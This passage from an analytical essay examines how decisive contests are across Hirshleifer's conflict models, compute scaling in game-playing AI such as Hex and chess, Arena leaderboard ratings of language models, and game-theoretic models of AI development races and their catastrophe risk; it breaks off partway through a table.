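This is good evidence that people respond to such incentives roughly as the theory predicts. It cannot show how decisive real conflicts are, because the experimenters chose the contest success function.

### When anarchy breaks down

In the paradox of power, each side's resources are safe and only the income is in dispute. If the sides can also seize land or other resources, the winner of one round has more to fight with in the next. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) found that such a system can last without any authority above it only if decisiveness is low enough and incomes stay above the minimum the contestants need to survive.

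Suppose two sides hold land in the ratio 1.5 to 1, and each puts the same fraction of its land into fighting. If the ratio form then divides the land again, the new ratio is the old one raised to the power m, the decisiveness of the contest. When m is below 1, repeated rounds move the sides towards equality. With m = 0.5, for example, the ratio falls to 1.22 after one round and 1.11 after two. When m is above 1, the larger side eventually holds nearly everything. With m = 2, the ratio rises to 2.25, then 5.1, then 25.6.

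Even when the balance between the two sides holds, fighting can leave them too little to live on. In the paradox-of-power example, fighting uses up a fraction m/(1 + m) of all resources until the poorer side runs out, which is a third at m = 0.5 and half at m = 1. If the remaining half cannot feed everyone, the arrangement collapses although neither side has beaten the other. Hirshleifer expected anarchy that broke down to end in either disorder or organised rule, such as a hierarchy.

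Duffy and Kim tested a related model. In each of 30 rounds, ten participants chose to be either producers or predators, and producers also decided how much time to spend on defence. The theory predicted that about 77% would become predators and that producers would spend about 77% of their time on defence. Total output would then be about 5% of what the group could produce in peace.

On the whole, the groups came close to this equilibrium, but producers often defended themselves too little, which attracted more predators. In a few rounds of one session, everyone chose predation, so nobody produced anything. The experiment always divided output by the ratio form with m = 1, so these collapses do not test Hirshleifer's threshold. They look more like failures of coordination. When one participant could set the level of defence for all producers, the groups reached an equilibrium without predators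 much faster.

### Budget limits and hidden information

A limited budget may keep a side from making the effort it would choose. In the earlier contest with m = 1, a prize of 100 and one side twice as effective, each side spends 22.2 and the stronger side wins 67% of the time. If the weaker side has only 10 to spend, the stronger side cuts its effort to 17.4 and still wins 78% of the time. If the stronger side has only 10, the weaker side raises its effort to 24.7, and the stronger side's chance of winning falls to 45%.

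A budget limit matters even more in the all-pay auction. If the weaker side can bid at most 20, the stronger side needs only 10 to match that, and it usually bids 10. The weaker side stays out of nine contests in ten. The stronger side's chance of winning rises from 75% to 99%, almost what it would be with equal fixed efforts.

Hidden information can have a similar effect. In the auction above, each side knew what the prize was worth to the other, so both had to randomise their bids to avoid being outguessed. Suppose instead that each side knows only its own valuation, and that each valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. In equilibrium, a side that values the prize at v bids v²/200. A side with a valuation of 80 bids 32, a side with a valuation of 40 bids 8, and the side with the higher valuation always wins. If these two sides had known each other's valuations, the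 one with the higher valuation would have won only 75% of the time.

This result requires both sides to be equally uncertain about each other. Suppose instead that side 1's valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and side 2's anywhere between 0 and 200. In equilibrium, side 1 bids as much at a valuation of 80 as side 2 does at 128, so side 1 wins with a valuation of 80 when side 2's is 120. At low valuations side 2 bids more aggressively, and it wins with a valuation of 10 when side 1's is 20.

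Hidden information also affects which contests take place. Fighting uses up resources, so two sides that agree on the likely result can usually both gain by settling. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe incomplete information as one of the standard explanations for why rivals sometimes fight anyway. They add that even with complete information, a side that cares enough about the future may prefer to fight now, because a victory would weaken its rival for years and a settlement would not.

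## From computing power to win rate in game-playing AI

Game-playing programs avoid most of the problems that make decisiveness hard to measure in wars and lawsuits. A researcher sets each program's computing power, chooses which programs play each other, and can run thousands of games in an afternoon. Decisiveness, m, is the Elo gain from a tenfold increase in computing power, divided by 400, just as it is for any other input.

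### Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) made the first careful measurement, using the game Hex. In Hex, players take turns placing tokens, and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. Jones trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 using AlphaZero, a method in which a program starts with random moves and improves by playing itself, looking ahead with a tree search. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the networks during training and had those for each board size play one another, with 1,024 games per pair.

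Jones then picked out the strongest snapshot at each level of training compute, the total number of calculations used in training. The ratings of these snapshots start close to random play, rise by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute, and level off at perfect play. While ratings are rising, the exponent m is therefore about 1.25. In this range, a program with ten times its rival's training compute has odds of 10^1.25, or 17.8 to 1, which is a 95% chance of winning. With twice the compute, its chance is 70%.

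Jones's summary is that a player with twice the compute wins roughly two thirds of games. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, point out that exactly two thirds would mean an exponent m of 1, whereas they estimate about 1.3 for Hex. The difference hardly matters when compute is doubled, but a hundredfold lead gives odds of 100 to 1 if m is 1 and about 400 to 1 if m is 1.3.

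A company that tests twice as many ideas as its rival also has a two-thirds chance of finding the best one. Jones, who credits the AI researcher Paul Christiano with the comparison, suggested that each Hex program might in effect have a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, and that the program with the better strategy wins. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a contestant who keeps the best of many independent attempts gains exactly 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in attempts.

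The Hex curve is somewhat steeper than that. The pool explanation fits only if ten times the compute produces about 18 times as many strategies. This is possible, since training builds on earlier games instead of starting over, but nobody has identified the strategies in the pool. Jones treated the resemblance as a coincidence unless it also appeared in other games.

Liu and colleagues used the 400-point line to judge four AI agents on fourteen open-ended programming and research problems. Early in a session, several agents gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes). By 100 million tokens, the average gain across the problems was below 400 points for all four agents, so starting independent attempts would have added more than continuing the same one.

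### Smaller exponents in other games

Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero programs on Connect Four and on Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which players rotate a quarter of the board after each move. They found an m of 0.55 for both games. A program with ten times its rival's training compute therefore has odds of 3.5 to 1, or a 78% chance of winning. To reach 95%, it needs about 210 times its rival's compute, compared with about 11 times in Hex.

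They could not explain why Hex is so much steeper, but they mention the different games and network designs as possible reasons. Jones varied both the depth and the width of the networks, while they varied only the width. They also left most of the training settings untuned, and warn that tuning could change the exponents. Draws may contribute too, since they are possible in the other two games but not in Hex.

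The exponent m also depends on the input. When Neumann and Gros trained every network for the same large number of steps, regardless of the compute required, m was 0.88 for network size in Connect Four. A program whose network is ten times the size of its rival's then wins 88% of the time, but it also needs far more compute to train.

All these ratings come mostly from games between similar programs, which might share the same blind spots. To check this, Neumann and Gros rated their Connect Four programs again, using only games against a perfect solver and weakened versions of it. The exponent for network size was almost identical. This is reassuring about ordinary opponents, but the test did not include an opponent trained to find a program's weaknesses, like the one that beat KataGo.

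*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax. Two programs played the same set of game levels, and the higher score on each level counted as a win. Each tenfold increase in training compute raised Elo by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, and the fitted lines predicted strength well at up to a hundred times more compute. The exponents are close to those for Connect Four, even though the programs in these games cannot affect each other's play.

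| Game | m for training compute | Chance of winning with twice the compute | With ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 1.25 | 70% | 95% |
| Starpilot | 0.60 | 60% | 80% |
| Craftax | 0.56 | 60% | 78% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 0.55 | 59% | 78% |
| Oware | 0.37 | 56% | 70% |

The figure for Oware, an African game of sowing and capturing seeds, is the least reliable, because the largest networks failed to train properly. Neumann and Gros (2024) investigated this failure in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* and found that in both Oware and checkers, strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. The programs had not reached perfect play, since Oware programs trained with other settings became stronger.

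Their explanation is that captures empty the board in both games, so many different games finish in the same few positions. The largest Oware networks learned these endings better than smaller networks did, but lost what they had learned about openings. The improvement in endings didn't make up for this loss, because a simple search can solve most endings anyway. The evidence is clearer for Oware than for checkers. A developer who notices the problem can go back to a smaller network, so the extra compute is wasted but doesn't have to make the program worse.

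### Perfect play and draws

Training a Hex program to near-perfect play on a 9×9 board took Jones a little under three hours on one graphics card. More compute than that doesn't improve its play. A program with a tenth of the compute needed for perfect play wins about 5% of games against one that has just enough or one that has a thousand times more. If both programs have enough, their chances are even, however much more compute one has than the other.

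The compute needed for perfect play grows sevenfold each time the board gains one row and one column. If that trend continued, a 13×13 board would need about 2,400 times as much compute as a 9×9 board. A lead in compute therefore stays useful for longer in a harder game.

In chess, draws flatten the curve relating computing power to score. Stockfish's *Useful data*, a collection of test results for the free chess program, includes a match between two copies of it, one with eight times the other's thinking time. The copy with more time won 561 games, lost 5 and drew 434. Counting each draw as half a win, it scored 78%, which is equivalent to a lead of 218 Elo points and gives an m of about 0.6 for thinking time. Leaving out the draws, its odds of winning were 112 to 1, which gives an m of about 2.3.

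In two other matches, one copy ran on eight processor threads and the other on one. With ten seconds per player for the game, plus a tenth of a second per move, the eight-thread copy led by 327 Elo points. With six times as much time, it led by only 179. The share of draws rose from 25% to 52%, but the eight-thread copy's odds of winning a decided game did not fall. They were 107 to 1 in the faster match and 159 to 1 in the slower one, although the second figure rests on only three losses.

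Engine testers can reduce the number of draws by starting from unbalanced openings and having each program play both sides. In the one-minute games, Stockfish 17 was 72 Elo points stronger than Stockfish 14 from balanced openings and 164 points stronger from unbalanced ones.

The lead depends less on the openings when it is stated as a multiple of thinking time. In the ten-second games, Stockfish 14 needed four to six times its opponent's thinking time to score evenly from balanced openings, and six to eight times from unbalanced ones. In the one-minute games, it was still slightly behind with eight times as much, and the developers estimate that it would need about 16 times as much to score evenly.

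### More search during play

A program can also use computing power during the game, to look further ahead. Jones found that on the 9×9 Hex board, a program trained with ten times the compute could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search. This trade-off held until the program barely searched. But for a given network, extra search eventually stopped helping. A larger network also takes longer to evaluate each position. When Neumann and Gros fixed the total compute per move in Connect Four, larger networks could search fewer positions, and beyond a certain point, further increases in size no longer improved play as they had before.

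Chess programs show how much the exponent can change. For *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained an AlphaZero-style program for two and a half days on eight graphics processors and measured its strength at several levels of search.

| Searches per move | Elo rating | Gain from ten times the search | m over that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,456 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 | 1.17 |
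| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 | 0.47 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 | 0.34 |

Each rating has a margin of error of about 50 points, so chance could explain the difference between the last two gains, but not the sharp drop before them. Some of the drop probably comes from draws, which were more common at the higher levels. Braun also ran up to 16 searches in parallel at those levels, which saves time but makes each search a little less effective.

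At very low levels of search, the exponent can rise before it falls. In Blass's forum post *stockfish increasing returns with low nodes*, raising Stockfish's fixed limit from 100 to 200 positions per move added only 40 Elo points, while raising it from 3,125 to 6,250 added 286, an exponent m of 2.4. The gains are much smaller at longer thinking times. In rebel13.nl's *time odds matches*, Komodo Dragon 2.5 gained 55 points when its time doubled from one second to two and 34 when it doubled from eight to sixteen, so the exponent fell from about 0.46 to 0.28.

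This makes it risky to extrapolate from one measurement to a much larger lead. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) converts Elo gains into efficiency gains using a constant from the Stockfish project, whose developers derived it from speed-ups of 16% or less. The constant implies 329 points per tenfold speed-up, or an m of 0.82. At that rate, eight times the thinking time would add 297 points, but it added 218 in the match between the two copies.

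The evidence for Go is much weaker. A participant in the forum discussion *How many playouts did KataGo typically get during that amount of time* estimated that doubling KataGo's performance is worth "easily more than 100 Elo", which implies an m above 0.8. *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts an older result, that AlphaGo gained around 200 points from running on a cluster of machines, but we can't calculate an exponent from this without knowing the cluster's effective speed.

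### Bounded and unbounded measures of a lead

According to *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, Stockfish can match the best human players by searching fewer than 100,000 positions per move, which takes a PC a fraction of a second. The Stockfish FAQ explains that with more time the program is so much stronger than humans that its rating on the human scale is almost impossible to measure, because a human would have to score at least a few wins and draws against it. The Stockfish 19 announcement reports a gain of up to 44 Elo points over version 18, with more than three times as many game pairs won as lost, but a human opponent could not notice the difference.

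*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) turns this observation into a general argument. It compares a frontier developer, whose spending on compute grows exponentially, with a "meek" developer, whose spending stays constant. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms help both, so the meek developer's effective compute also grows exponentially, but more slowly. The paper finds that whether the gap in performance eventually closes depends on how we measure performance.

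Suppose m is 1, and both developers start level with an opponent that never improves. The frontier developer's effective compute grows tenfold each year and the meek developer's grows threefold.

| Year | Frontier's win rate against the fixed opponent | Meek developer's win rate against the fixed opponent | Frontier's lead in Elo points | Frontier's win rate against the meek developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
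| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 90.9% | 75.0% | 209 | 76.9% |
| 2 | 99.0% | 90.0% | 418 | 91.7% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 98.8% | 837 | 99.2% |

The gap between the two developers' win rates against the fixed opponent widens to 16 percentage points in the first year, then shrinks to about one point by the fourth. Over the same period, the frontier developer's chance of beating the meek developer rises from 50% to nearly 100%.

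Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as a win rate against a fixed opponent or the percentage of correct answers on a test. On a measure that has no upper limit and grows smoothly enough, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Elo ratings that rise linearly with the logarithm of compute grow much faster than that, and Bradley–Terry strength grows faster still.

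The choice between the two kinds of measure also matters outside games. Suppose one AI system makes an error on 1% of steps and another on 0.1%. Many users would find their single-step success rates of 99% and 99.9% equally good. But if a single error causes a task to fail, the first system has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps, and the second a task of 693. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that analysts must decide which measure reflects what users value before asking whether a gap is closing.

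The proofs cover the long run, so they depend on the fitted curves continuing. In Hex and Connect Four the curves level off, because strength reaches a ceiling at perfect play. Chess programs may be close to a ceiling too. According to seminar notes from the University at Buffalo, it is plausible that the best current programs, given two hours plus 30 seconds per move, would score at least 25% against any possible opponent. If so, no opponent could be more than 191 Elo points above them under those conditions, however much computing power it had.

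Prizes that go to whoever is best follow neither pattern. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a government contract for the model that performs best on some measure. The frontier developer can win that contract every year even as a rival's score approaches its own, because any lead is enough. A larger lead doesn't earn it more, and a small increase in compute could let a close rival overtake it and win the whole contract. If the buyer could measure performance exactly, the contest would be as decisive as an all-pay auction.

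A real buyer has to rely on a test, which adds its own noise. In year four of the example, a match between the two programs would almost always identify the stronger one. But if each program instead played 100 games against the fixed opponent, both would win all 100 about 29% of the time, and the buyer would have to choose on some other basis.

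## Language models compared head to head

Arena, the best-known public test of language models, the programs behind chatbots, uses visitors' votes instead of an answer key. The website began as a project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types any request, receives answers from two anonymous models, and then votes for the better answer, calls a tie or marks both as bad. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) introduced the design along with a release of 100,000 votes. By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had collected 9.24 million votes on 427 models for its text leaderboard.

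### From votes to ratings

Arena fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once and reports the strengths on the Elo scale. A tie normally counts as half a win for each side, like a draw in chess. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), which fits the model to 1.8 million Arena votes, also counts "both are bad" as half a win for each side. A request that both models fail then has the same effect on the ratings as one that both answer perfectly.

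Arena also adjusts for style, because voters may prefer an answer for its length or its bullet points. It adds terms for these differences to the fit, so a rating lead describes how often a model would win if the two answers had the same style.

### First against tenth

In the week to 29 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text board with 1,527 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was tenth with 1,501, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese news site IT之家. The 26-point gap gives Gemini an expected score of 53.7% against Claude. Given the margins of error on the two ratings, it could be from about 52% to 55%.

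The highest-rated open-weight model, which anyone can download, was Kimi K3 from the Beijing company Moonshot, in 22nd place with a rating of 1,488. Gemini 4 Carbon's expected score against it is 55.6%. The table gives the same comparisons on other versions of the leaderboard, all from autumn 2026.

| Leaderboard | First place's lead over tenth | Expected score against tenth | Expected score against Kimi K3 |
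|---|---|---|---|
| Text, all prompts | 26 | 53.7% | 55.6% |
| Text, hard prompts | 25 | 53.6% | 54.4% |
| Text, ties dropped | 36 | 55.2% | 57.0% |
| Text, no style adjustment | 35 | 55.0% | – |
| Web development | 77 | 60.9% | 72.0% |

Even very old models do not lose every vote. On Arena's text board in mid-November, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 was 250 points behind the leader, which gives it an expected score of 19% against that model. After more than three years of progress, the leader's advantage is about the same as that of a chess player rated 250 points above an opponent. Few people would now call the two models comparable, so a small lead on Arena need not mean a small difference in ability.

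### Easy prompts, ties and style

If most visitors ask for things that any good model can do, the top models will get similar ratings. Arena's operators therefore built a separate leaderboard for harder prompts. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) explains that they score each prompt on criteria such as domain knowledge, complexity and problem-solving, and count it as harder if it meets several of them.

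The leading models are no further apart on hard prompts than they are overall. On 22 November, the gap between first and tenth place was 25 points on Arena's hard-prompt board and 26 on the full board. A much smaller model, Granite 4.1 8B, was 227 points behind the leader on hard prompts and 222 behind overall. One reason may be that the hard-prompt category is broad, since it contains 48% of all votes. Another may be that answers to harder questions can be harder to judge. For example, someone who asks about a tax rule they don't know may be unable to tell which of two confident answers is wrong.

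Dropping ties changes expected scores slightly. In mid-November, about a quarter of the votes involving the top models were ties, and dropping them raised the leader's expected score against the tenth model from 54.2% to 55.2% on Arena's boards.

Style matters little at the top of Arena's leaderboard. The gap between first and tenth was 35 points in an autumn snapshot of the unadjusted board and 29 points on the style-adjusted board in mid-November, although the two snapshots may not cover the same models.

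The right adjustment for style may depend on who votes. *RSI Arena* (2026) used Arena's method to estimate style effects from votes in its own, smaller arena. Its coefficient for list items was 0.29 in the first stage and 0.22 in the second, compared with the 0.03 Arena published in 2024. These estimates come from only 795 and 1,096 votes, but even the lower ends of their 95% intervals are at least twice Arena's value. An adjustment that suits one group of voters could therefore leave some of the style effect in another group's ratings.

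### Models from the same family

Many of the top-ranked models are closely related. In late November, six of the top ten were from Anthropic and three were from Google. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (*Similar Models, Broken Odds*, 2026) used 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024 to test whether one rating per model gives the right odds between related models.

Each kind of pair had its own decisiveness parameter, set at 1 for unrelated models. With ties excluded, the parameter was 1.37 for two versions of one model, 1.26 for two sizes from the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decided votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, compared with the 60.3% implied by their results against other models.

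Shared luck could explain this. If two models tend to do well or badly on the same prompts, that part of their luck cancels out when they meet, and less noise is left to hide the difference between them. With bell-curve noise and a correlation of ρ between the two models' luck, decisiveness rises by a factor of

1/√(1 − ρ)

compared with a pair whose luck is independent. A factor of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47. Voters who compare two nearly identical answers on the few details that differ would produce the same pattern, and the votes cannot show which explanation is right.

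Voters also called ties more often between versions of one model (44% of comparisons) than between unrelated models (35%). When Bakshi and colleagues counted ties as half wins, the factor for versions of one model fell from 1.37 to 1.19.

This makes the published odds between relatives slightly too even, but it cannot explain why the leaders are so close. Gemini 4 Carbon's 15-point lead over its sibling Gemini 4 Neon implies an expected score of 52.2%, and multiplying that lead by 1.26 would raise the score to only 52.7%. The correction does not apply to Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over Claude Opus 4.7, because they come from different labs. It matters more to a lab testing whether its new version beats the old one. Bakshi and colleagues estimate that about 260 direct votes between the two versions would measure the new one's win rate to within 3 percentage points, while votes against other models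 would leave an error of about 2.5 points however many the lab collected.

Another experiment tested what happens when a near-copy joins the contest, as when a second left-wing candidate enters an election. Four language models acted as judges and made 138,400 choices among two or three answers. The odds of choosing the other original contestant over model A were about 10% higher when the third answer came from a sibling of A than when it came from an unrelated model. The sibling took a larger share of A's votes than of the other contestant's, contrary to the assumption that a new contestant reduces everyone's chances in the same proportion. Within single prompts, the effect was only about 3% and could have been zero.

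### How noisy are the voters?

Some visitors surely vote carelessly, but careless votes would have to be extremely common to hide a one-sided contest. If some fraction of votes are cast at random, the leader's margin above 50% shrinks by that fraction. If half of all votes were random, the leader's 53.7% would mean that it wins 57.4% of the careful votes. If four in five were random, it would still win only 68.5% of the careful votes.

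Bakshi and colleagues estimated that between 0% and 7% of their language-model judges' choices were random. No such estimate exists for Arena's human voters, but *Chatbot Arena* reported that their votes agree well with those of experts.

Votes can split because people's tastes differ as well as because they read carelessly. If 54% of people prefer one model's manner and 46% prefer the other's, the vote will split 54 to 46 however carefully they read, even though each person might always choose the same model. The rating then reflects how many people prefer each model. To separate taste from carelessness, Arena would have to show the same pair of answers to the same person twice and to different people once each.

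### Private testing and uneven sampling

In 2025 critics found that Arena let a handful of companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The critics also found that proprietary models appeared in more comparisons than open ones.

Choosing the best of many scores inflates a rating even if all the versions are equally good. If the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 5 points, which is typical of a new model on the current board, the highest-scoring of 27 equal versions will be rated about 10 points too high on average. Ten points change the expected score by only 1.4 percentage points, but they separated third place from eighth in late November. Fresh votes after release would remove this error.

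If tuning a model to please Arena's voters gives it a real advantage, that advantage would persist in fresh votes. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying that the released version was not tuned this way, "so it's further down". The higher-ranked version may have been better only at winning votes.

Uneven sampling does less direct harm. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, appearing in more comparisons makes a language model's rating more precise, not higher. Bakshi and colleagues also checked whether Arena's sampling of newly launched models could explain their results on related models, and found no sign that it did.

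### When the answer has to work

The web-development board uses the same kind of vote, but the voters compare websites they can use. According to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, a model has to create an application that is appealing and does what the user intended. Voters don't need expertise to notice that a button does nothing when they click it.

The models are much further apart on the web-development board. Gemini 4 Carbon's expected score against Kimi K3 is 55.6% on the text board and 65.5% on the web-development board, although both models ran at the same settings on both boards. The order also changes. Claude Fable 5.2 is 25 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon in text but 53 points ahead in web development, though at a slightly different setting.

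A lead on a leaderboard like this may not last. Coutures, Drew and Holmes reported in *What the New Kimi K3 Model Really Means* that Kimi K3 topped an Arena coding leaderboard when it came out in July 2026, ahead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's best public models. By late November, Kimi K3 was 23rd in web development.

Arena also ranks models as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. That board gives each model's net improvement in per cent instead of an Elo rating, so we cannot convert the scores into win rates. The scores vary widely, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 27.4% and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 3.9%, according to IT之家. On the text board, the same two models at the same settings are 19 points apart, which gives the higher-rated one an expected score of 52.7%.

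### Chess, Werewolf and poker

The rules of a game decide who wins, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's taste. In August 2025 Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data-science competitions, held a knockout chess tournament for eight general-purpose language models, with four games per match. OpenAI's o3 won all 12 of its games. Its first-round opponent, Moonshot's Kimi K2, forfeited every game after repeatedly failing to name a legal move. In the final, o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by 4–0.

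These models are almost level on Arena. In mid-November 2026, o3 had 1,432 points, Kimi K2 1,418 and Grok 4 1,411, so o3's expected score against Grok 4 is 53%. At that rate, o3 would win four games in a row 8% of the time. Four games are too few to measure the gap in chess, but the 12 wins together are stronger evidence, because a player who wins 78% of games has a 5% chance of winning 12 in a row.

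The deception game Werewolf gave an equally lopsided result. A few players are secretly werewolves, and the villagers try to identify them through discussion and vote them out. In 2025, the AI company Foaster had seven models play 210 games, ten for each pair. GPT-5 won 58 of its 60 games, so it must have won at least eight of its ten against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came second with 38 wins. But Gemini 2.5 Pro is about ten points ahead of GPT-5 on Arena's text board.

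A contest can have a clear winner and still depend heavily on luck. Every hand of poker has a winner, yet the best 1% of the online players studied by Potter van Loon and colleagues would still trail the worst 1% in about 29% of 1,000-hand runs, if their edge grows with the square root of the number of hands. A poker tournament between language models therefore needs thousands of hands before its final ranking is a good guide to skill. Organisers can reduce the luck by dealing the same cards twice with the seats swapped, so that neither model benefits from better cards.

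### Negotiation

Both negotiators can gain from a deal, so the result is a division of the gains instead of a win. In an experiment at Anthropic, AI agents bought and sold belongings on behalf of 69 employees. Agents running on the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, got prices that were on average a few dollars per item better than those on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 got.

Such an advantage can look small or decisive, depending on what we measure. Suppose a seller would accept $10 and a buyer would pay $20, so they have $10 to divide. The stronger agent gets 55% of it on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points from deal to deal. It earns an average of only 50 cents more than it would from an even split, and it gets the larger share in 63% of deals. Over 100 independent deals, it is almost certain to earn more in total than the weaker agent, even though its expected share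 of each deal is still 55%.

### The same pair in different contests

If o3 has a 53% chance of winning each vote against Grok 4, and no vote is a tie, it wins a majority of 100 votes about 70% of the time and a majority of 1,000 about 97% of the time. If a company runs a large blind trial and gives the whole contract to the winner, the slightly stronger model is therefore nearly certain to be chosen, even though each vote is close to even.

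Chess separates the two models for another reason. It depends on finding legal moves and avoiding blunders for dozens of turns, and a gap in those skills may have little effect on answers to everyday requests. Arena's rating combines many skills, in proportions set by what its visitors ask for, and also depends on the visitors' tastes. Predicting the odds in another contest between the same two models requires measuring the skill that contest depends on, because no choice of decisiveness parameter could turn Gemini 2.5 Pro's small lead on Arena into GPT-5's large lead at Werewolf.

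## What makes AI races, cyber conflict, markets and war noisy or decisive

Better AI could help a developer build the next system first, a hacker break into a network, a company win customers or an army win a battle. The same lead may give very different odds of winning in each case, because the inputs, the role of luck and what counts as winning all differ. Researchers can measure decisiveness in Hex by running thousands of games, but they cannot rerun an AI race. Models of AI races therefore mostly assume a value for decisiveness, and their conclusions often depend on that value.

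### Development races

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assumes the steepest possible contest, in which the team with the highest score always builds AI first. Each team's score is its capability minus its precautions. Precautions range from 0 to 1, and the winner's level equals the probability that its AI works safely instead of causing a disaster. A team can therefore raise its score by accepting more risk.

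Suppose the leading team is 0.3 ahead, everyone knows it, and each team values a rival's safe success half as much as its own. In equilibrium, the leader sets its precautions at 0.6. To catch up, the second team would have to cut its precautions to 0.3, but it values a 30% chance of its own safe success no more than a 60% chance of the leader's. The leader wins every time, but with a 40% risk of disaster. With a lead of 0.5, the leader could take full precautions and still win.

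*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to this model by using the difference form, so the log-odds of winning are k times the gap in scores. A side that drops all precautions adds 1 to its score, which multiplies its odds of winning by e^k. The table shows what this version implies when each side values its rival's safe success at a tenth of its own. Where capabilities are unknown, each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

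| k | Odds for a side that drops all precautions against an equal, fully careful rival | Disaster risk, capabilities unknown | Disaster risk, both sides known to be equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 3% | 26% |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 23% | 56% |
| 10 | 22,000 to 1 | 36% | 78% |
| No limit | Certain win | 44% | 100% |

With k = 2, a side that cuts its precautions from 1 to 0.9 raises its chance of winning from 50% to 55%, but its expected payoff falls from 0.55 to 0.54. So neither side takes any risk. With k = 5, the same cut raises the chance of winning to 62% and the payoff to 0.60.

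Decisiveness also affects whether secrecy makes a race more dangerous. In one of Emery-Xu and colleagues' examples, keeping each side's capabilities secret from the other raises the risk if k is below about 6 and lowers it if k is higher. The difference can be tiny, though: for the same example without any luck, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of 49.5% with or without secrecy.

### Luck that rivals share

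Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers must search through many ideas to find one that works, and high when a technology is a new version of an existing one. They acknowledge that decisiveness is hard to quantify. Their main illustration is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 it would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain and began to favour speed over safety.

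But uncertainty about the technology makes a race noisy only if it affects the two sides differently. Suppose a bomb might take two years or ten, and one side works 20% faster. That side finishes first either way. The slower side can win only if its rival has worse luck, such as spending three years on a design that fails.

The same problem affects *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which models two states that can either pause or race towards superintelligence. The paper sets k at 1/σ, where σ represents uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But if it is impossible, neither state wins, and the weaker one is no better off. The formula makes more sense if σ describes the luck in each state's own research programme.

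Racing adds 0.15 to a state's effective lead, but if that state wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe. A state that races while an equal rival pauses wins 82% of the time when σ is 0.1 and 68% when σ is 0.2. Suppose the rival is sure to race and the loser gets nothing. With σ at 0.1, pausing is then the better choice only if a catastrophe is at least 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. With σ at 0.2, the threshold falls to 2.2 times.

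More luck can make a pause less attractive. Under the same formulas, a state with a lead of 0.3 does better to pause when σ is 0.1, however small the harm from a catastrophe. When σ is 0.2, that harm has to be at least 0.15 times the value of a safe win, because the leader has more reason to fear losing.

### Arriving first and winning the market

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies the difference form to arrival dates, with k set to 0.075 per month. A one-year lead then multiplies a lab's odds of becoming the commercial leader by 2.5. A lab that arrives a year before its two rivals has a 55% chance of becoming the leader, compared with 33% if all three arrive together.

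Nothing random affects the arrival dates in this model, so the race to finish first is perfectly decisive. The contest for the market is noisy, partly because customers can switch to an AI model released later.

Gan's assumptions also imply a value of m for computing power. A lab that finishes in 18 months would need 22.1 months with half as much compute for research. That 4.1-month lead gives odds of 1.36 to 1, or an m of 0.44. With a tenth of the compute, the lab would need 33 months, and a rival with the full amount would have odds of 3.1 to 1. In Hex, a tenfold lead in training compute gives much higher odds, 17.8 to 1. Two of Gan's assumptions keep m low: research speeds up only with the square root of compute, and everyone's compute doubles every six months, which lets a slower lab catch up on hardware quickly.

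The same lead looks larger in capability than in time. When the faster lab finishes, the lab with half the compute is only 44% of the way along Gan's capability scale, because progress accelerates towards the end. A contest that depends on who has the better system on a particular day could therefore be much more one-sided than one that depends on when each lab finishes.

Gan also tested how the labs' behaviour changes with decisiveness. "Takeoff" here means the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

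| k per month | Odds from a one-year lead | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
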